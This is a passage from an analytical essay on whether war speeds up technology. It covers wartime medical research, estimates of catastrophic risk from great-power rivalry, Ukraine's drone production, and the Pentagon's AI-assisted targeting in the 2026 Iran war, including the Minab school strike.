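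The rest of the record was mixed. After Japan cut off supplies of quinine, the standard malaria drug, researchers identified and synthesised over 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute, but the best new candidate came too late and the armed forces relied on a drug that already existed. Vaccine research was more successful. Gross and Sampat cite a count showing that wartime research by American agencies helped to produce new or improved vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases that vaccines could prevent by the end of the century.

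For every 100 American servicemen who died of injuries, 102 died of disease in the First World War and 7 in the Second. Not all of this improvement came from wartime research, because the 1918 influenza pandemic had raised the earlier figure and doctors already had the first antibacterial drugs by 1939.

The benefits also lasted. Subjects that scientists had barely studied before 1940, such as antibiotics and steroids, grew rapidly after the war if the committee had supported them. Significantly more new medicines emerged in the 1950s and 1960s from the types of drug it had worked on. Some of these subjects might have grown anyway, and Gross and Sampat do not credit the committee with all of the growth. *A National Medical Response to Crisis* (2020), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, adds that the American government had mostly withdrawn from medicine after earlier wars but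 stayed involved after World War II.

These results show that redirection can favour protection as well as weapons, but not that the two balance. Medicine received only 5 per cent of OSRD's spending, and the army's needs determined which diseases took priority. Antibiotics and vaccines help against epidemics and some biological weapons, but no medical advance of the 1940s offered much protection against a nuclear explosion. Whether a war makes people safer from a particular danger depends on whether a defence is possible and whether the armed forces want it.

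### Accidents, war and spread

Danzig thinks even a successful defence policy can add to the danger. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the American think tank CNAS, he accepts that the United States has good reasons to seek better military technology than its rivals. But he argues that superiority helps mainly by deterring attacks, and deterrence does not prevent accidents. He expects complex new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology to fail in ways their makers did not foresee. He also expects rivals to copy them soon, perhaps with less money and concern for safety. As the United States succeeds in developing more of these technologies, he expects someone to lose control of them more often.

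Danzig's claim that spread almost always follows soon after invention is too general. The British used gas five months after the Germans did at Ypres, and the Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, because the plants needed to make them are expensive and other governments try to stop the weapons from spreading. His argument is more convincing for pathogens and software, which cost much less to copy.

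Richard Danzig recommends planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, designing systems that can recover from failure, and helping opponents to control their own technology. He does not recommend falling behind, and in a later ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he criticised the American military for giving too little weight to AI and cyber. A government could in principle move faster and take more care, but the two compete for the same engineers and testing time.

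Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, and the Canadian think tank CIGI consider a wider set of dangers. Their *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* identifies seven effects of competition and groups them by whether they make war more likely, make accidents more likely, or spread dangerous technologies. It concludes that fiercer competition would probably raise the risk of catastrophe through most of these effects, but that their size is very uncertain, as is the direction of some.

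### Clare's estimate

Clare tried to quantify the danger. In an earlier *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge, he described five routes from tension between great powers to catastrophe: failure to co-operate on other global problems, a technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive a later disaster. He attributed most of the risk to the first two.

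In his 2022 post as poppinfresh, he put the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 at between 1 and 2 per cent. Such a disaster would cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Over 99 per cent of the risk in his model came from weapons that do not yet exist. He gave ranges for most of the steps, and the table uses the middle of each. He said only that the chance of someone inventing such weapons was above 50 per cent, so the 60 per cent used here is an assumption.

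| Step | If great powers fight | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this before 2100 | 35% | 65% |
| New weapons exist | 60% | 60% |
| Someone uses them | 50% | 17.5% |
| Their use causes an existential disaster | 12.75% | 7.55% |
| All four steps together | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The two columns add up to a little under 2 per cent. But the inputs are guesses, and the risk if great powers fight ranges from less than 0.1 per cent with Clare's lowest figures to more than 10 per cent with his highest. He expected some of his estimates to change by a factor of ten with more research, and wrote that several academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. His later profile for 80,000 Hours put the risk that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05 to 2 per cent.

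Clare's model leaves out any effect of tension on the speed of weapons development, but the table shows how this could change the risk. If tension raised the chance of new weapons from 60 to 75 per cent, the total risk would rise by a quarter, to about 2.3 per cent. If tension also led to defences that made the weapons a fifth less likely to cause a disaster, the total risk would return to its original level.

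The model also accounts for whether new weapons appear, but not when. If the 35 per cent chance of a great-power war is spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance that one breaks out between a weapon's arrival in 2070 and the end of the century is about 15 per cent. If rivalry brings the weapon forward to 2040, the chance is about 28 per cent. Defences and treaties would have the same 30 extra years to develop, but only if governments worked on them as urgently as on the weapon.

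## Drones and military AI in the wars of the 2020s

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, made small drones one of the main weapons on both sides. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners relied heavily on AI to prepare air strikes. Civilian companies and hobbyists had already developed most of the technology used in both wars, which was not true of the atomic bomb or the V-2.

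### Millions of drones

Ukraine turned to small drones because it was short of artillery shells, according to *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which costs $300 to $400 according to the website Just Security. Its operator watches live video from the drone's camera through a headset and steers the drone into the target.

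| Year | All drones made in Ukraine | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No reliable figure | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 600,000–800,000 | No reliable figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.2 million to over 2 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million |
| 2026 | 10 million a year, as claimed in July | Capacity for over 8 million |

For 2023, the lower figure comes from Georgetown Security Studies Review and the higher from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The estimates for FPV drones in 2024 vary widely, partly because some sources count the drones factories made and others count those the army received. The defence minister said the 3 million FPV drones obtained in 2025 were almost two and a half times the previous year's number (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

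The 2026 figures are less certain. In January a deputy defence minister announced a plan to make 7 million drones that year. By July President Zelensky was saying Ukraine made 10 million a year and aimed to make 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). In October the defence ministry said its purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) presents this in its headline as growth in production, but deliveries to one agency can also rise because it imports more or takes over purchases from other buyers.

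Wartime officials have reasons to exaggerate, but OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, gives similar figures for 2024 and 2025. It also reports that Ukraine set aside about $18.5 billion for domestic drones in 2025 and later added around $5 billion. Even if the official totals are much too high, output has grown several hundredfold since 2022.

Nearly all of this growth was in production. Hobbyists were racing FPV drones long before 2022, and the motors, cameras and batteries came from consumer electronics. The United States, which is far richer but has not had to defend a front line, makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites. Wealth and safety from attack mattered more than being at war in building the atomic bomb, but they seem to matter less for a $400 weapon than the need to use it every day.

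### Jamming and onboard targeting

Most FPV drones are controlled by radio, which the enemy can jam. The operator's side can change frequency, and the enemy then adjusts its jammers. Soldiers and engineers commonly say this cycle takes weeks or a few months, though neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army publishes the figures needed to measure it. In 2024 Russian units began flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect, and Ukrainian units later did the same.

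Developing a new kind of defence takes much longer than changing a frequency. Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed Shahed drones in the autumn of 2022. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and in February these accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. Even under constant attack, Ukraine took more than three years to produce a cheap defence on that scale. German engineers copied microwave radar in far less time, but they had a captured British set to work from.

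Onboard targeting is another way to counter jamming. The operator picks a target on the video, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. A more advanced system would find and choose the target itself, but this is much harder. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The developer also considered the risk of hitting civilians too high.

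The war has probably sped up the development of onboard targeting by some years. No civilian customer needs a cheap drone that can follow a camouflaged vehicle through jamming, and combat supplies footage that no test range could match. Britain has signed a deal for access to Ukrainian battlefield data, which its companies will use to develop swarms of AI-guided drones. But the image-recognition methods and small processors that these drones depend on came mainly from civilian research.

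### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The American armed forces planned their strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that grew out of a Pentagon AI programme begun in 2017. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, rank ways of attacking them and work out the fuel and weapons needed, which reduces hours or days of planning to minutes.

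Maven also used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). These totals don't show how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit with older software. There is clearer evidence that the armed forces adopted Maven very quickly. It had more than 100,000 users in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), and a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier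 systems.

Hitting targets faster did not win the war. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but Iran was still attacking ships and American bases in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

### The school at Minab

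On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian officials have said at least 175 people died.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building as a military target, and officers used those records to set the missile's coordinates.

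Early reports mostly blamed people. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti argued that AI might even have prevented it, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school. The base was also a fixed target, probably on a list people had compiled over decades, whereas the armed forces use AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets.

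Later reports described a larger role for haste and AI. In July three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings had appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. In September Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main targeting database. Officials also blamed short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI.

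Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings, so outsiders cannot determine how much the recommendation influenced the strike.

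The early and late accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, and a faster planning system then gave others less time to notice the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without having created the faulty intelligence.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one target record in 500 is wrong. If reviewers check 100 targets a day and catch nine in ten of the errors, they approve a mistaken strike about once every 50 days. If they have to check 1,000 a day and catch only half of the errors, they approve one every day, which is 50 times as many mistakes from ten times as many targets.

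Protecting against such mistakes did not require a scientific advance. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that these platforms can flag old data and request newer images. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. Some specialists now want software to check targets automatically against public maps, and The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has responded with a new programme of AI agents. This could well help if commanders allow time to act on the warnings, which they apparently did not do before Minab.

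### Commercial models in military use

The Iran war sped up the use of AI much more than the development of the underlying models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon uses the most capable commercial AI models on both classified and unclassified systems. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on allowing "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court.

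By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers, and the Maven work had moved months earlier. It could do this because several companies, including OpenAI and xAI, already sold suitable models. In the 1950s, by contrast, the weapons laboratories had to pay for the fastest computers because nobody else wanted them yet.

Military users may be behind civilian ones. One official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but it suggests the armed forces had more to gain from installing existing models properly than from paying for better ones.

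A war may contribute more to image recognition, which is more specialised. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Engineers could use images from thousands of strikes to improve Maven's results, but no published figures show whether they have. Such improvements would do little for general-purpose language models.

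### Military budgets and private investment

Large technology companies also spend far more on capital projects than the Pentagon requests for autonomous systems. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. For 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that those four companies spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. The plans for 2026 that Fortune reported in October total as much as $740 billion.

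| Spending | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Pentagon request for autonomy, fiscal 2026 | 13.4 |
| Pentagon request for drones and autonomous warfare, fiscal 2027 | Over 50 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 | About 410 |
| The same four companies, planned for 2026 | Up to 740 |

The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include warehouses and ordinary computing as well as AI, and the Pentagon's include much hardware that has little to do with AI. But the gap is too wide for these differences to reverse it.

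At its peak the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would now be around $125 billion a year. If a wartime government added that much to the $740 billion, the total would rise by 17 per cent, and AI would advance about 8 per cent faster, on the earlier assumption that a field's pace grows with the square root of effort. In 1942 the American government raised spending on the bomb more than a hundredfold, which on the same assumption would have made the work more than ten times as fast.

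A government fighting for survival could spend far more than $125 billion, but it would soon run short of chips, electricity and researchers. New chip factories and power stations take years to build. The people most capable of AI research are already doing it, whereas in 1940 most nuclear physicists were teaching or doing open research, and OSRD could bring them into war work. Much of the shift into AI that a war would otherwise cause has already happened in peacetime, for commercial reasons.

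War could still remove some obstacles that private money cannot. A government could give data centres priority for electricity, override local objections to power lines, and pay for several uncertain approaches that no company would fund. These powers might matter more than the extra money. Governments could also use them during intense rivalry without fighting.

### Lessons from electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that electricity, a general-purpose technology, is a better comparison for military AI than nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, which have fairly narrow uses and which writers on the subject invoke too often. General-purpose technologies give their main benefits only when other technologies change to fit them. When factory owners simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, they saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their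 factories so that each machine had its own motor.

Based on this history, Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to have broad military effects, just as electricity affected radio, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns. They expect these effects to take decades to spread through the different parts of an armed force. They also expect many of the effects to be indirect, because a more productive economy can make more weapons of every kind.

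They also expect countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology to benefit most. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to exploit electricity fully. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

This fits much of what has happened since 2022. Ukraine leads the world in one use of cheap drones, but it does not make the most capable AI models. At Minab, the Americans could plan strikes much faster but still relied on old, poorly connected databases, rather like a factory with a new motor and the old belts and shafts. If Ding and Dafoe are right, a war can speed up an army's adoption of AI, but the army's long-run strength will depend more on civilian industry, which a war could damage.

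The main weakness of the argument is that it rests largely on one historical case, and software spreads faster than electrical wiring. Maven had more than 100,000 users nine years after the original programme began, and the Pentagon replaced its language models within months. Unlike electric motors, AI systems can also help with the reorganisation, for example by cleaning up databases or rewriting old software. The delay for AI may therefore be years instead of decades. Even so, the school at Minab shows that an army can have access to a model long before it changes how it checks intelligence.

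### Whether military AI has become an arms race

In 2022 Clare wrote that military AI was not yet an arms race. The term usually means that rivals are building up weapons much faster than normal in response to each other. By that standard Ukraine and Russia are now clearly in an arms race over drones, including drones with onboard targeting. Each side increases production and changes its designs in response to the other, and Ukraine's output has grown much faster than in ordinary military procurement.

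For the United States and China, the answer is less certain. In January 2026 the American defence secretary promised an "AI-first" strategy, and the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous systems roughly quadrupled in a year. This is faster than normal growth, but some of the increase is a response to what drones have done in Ukraine and Iran. Reliable figures for Chinese military spending on AI are not available, and, as the missile gap showed, one side's budget is weak evidence of what its rival is doing. Clare's description no longer fits drones or American spending on autonomy, but the race to build the most capable general models is still mainly between companies.

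### How a great-power war could affect AI

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Unlike the wars in Ukraine and Iran, such a war could involve the countries that develop frontier AI models and make the chips they run on. It would push AI development in several directions at once.

Governments would probably take more control of laboratories and computing. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government may press a supplier even when other suppliers are available. Greater control could speed up development of the leading model without increasing total effort. Suppose three laboratories have equal computing power and the state merges them. Even if the armed forces take a third of the chips to run existing models, the merged laboratory has twice as much computing for research as any of the three had. But civilian users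 would lose access, and the state might rule out other approaches too early, as the Americans did with the centrifuge.

War would also weaken testing. Scharre is concerned that armed forces may tolerate unreliable AI, and the ignored warnings before Minab make that concern more credible. 80,000 Hours expects that tense relations could lead countries to neglect safety to develop technology faster. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers think the Pentagon has already put adoption ahead of effective governance. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject a weapon that misses, which is partly why Ukrainian developers are cautious about automatic targeting. But combat reveals missed targets much sooner than rare failures in a system that usually works.

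Secrecy would slow the spread of new methods to rivals, and also to civilian companies and independent safety researchers. Gross found that secrecy orders had both kinds of effect in the 1940s. For AI, the loss of outside scrutiny may matter more, because outsiders find many of the faults in published models. Nine months after the Minab strike, the public still could not read the inquiry. A government fighting a stronger enemy would have more reason to keep such failures secret.

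The loss of Taiwan's chip factories would slow AI development the most. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war between the United States and China could easily start there. Existing chips would keep working, but the supply of new ones would fall sharply. If the world's stock of AI computing normally doubled every year and the remaining factories could supply only a fifth of the new chips, the stock after two years would be 1.6 times its original size instead of four times. The United States and its allies might lose more than China at first, since they use more of these chips, and the American lead that Belfield and Ruhl described depended on them.

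Data centres would also be targets. They are large, cannot move and depend on outside electricity. The Kyiv Independent reported that a third data centre of the Russian technology company Yandex shut down after a reported drone attack. By August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and planned to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). A great power could do much more damage than Ukraine. Companies could spread their computing over more sites, but training a large model is easier when the chips are close together, so dispersal would slow progress even at the sites that survived.

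Because of these physical losses, open war is less likely than prolonged rivalry to speed up AI as a whole. Rivalry gives governments the same reasons to hurry while chip factories and data centres keep running. A war might still accelerate military uses, since an army can do a lot with existing models, and a government that expected to lose its chip supply might rush to use what it had.

Agreements to limit the pace of AI would suffer under either. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from 2022: China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest at American actions over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine. An agreement on AI would probably be more fragile than one on climate or biological weapons, because each side would have to trust that the other was not secretly training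 a more capable model. But a frightening crisis can also make leaders more willing to negotiate. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, though the United States and the Soviet Union had first come close to nuclear war.
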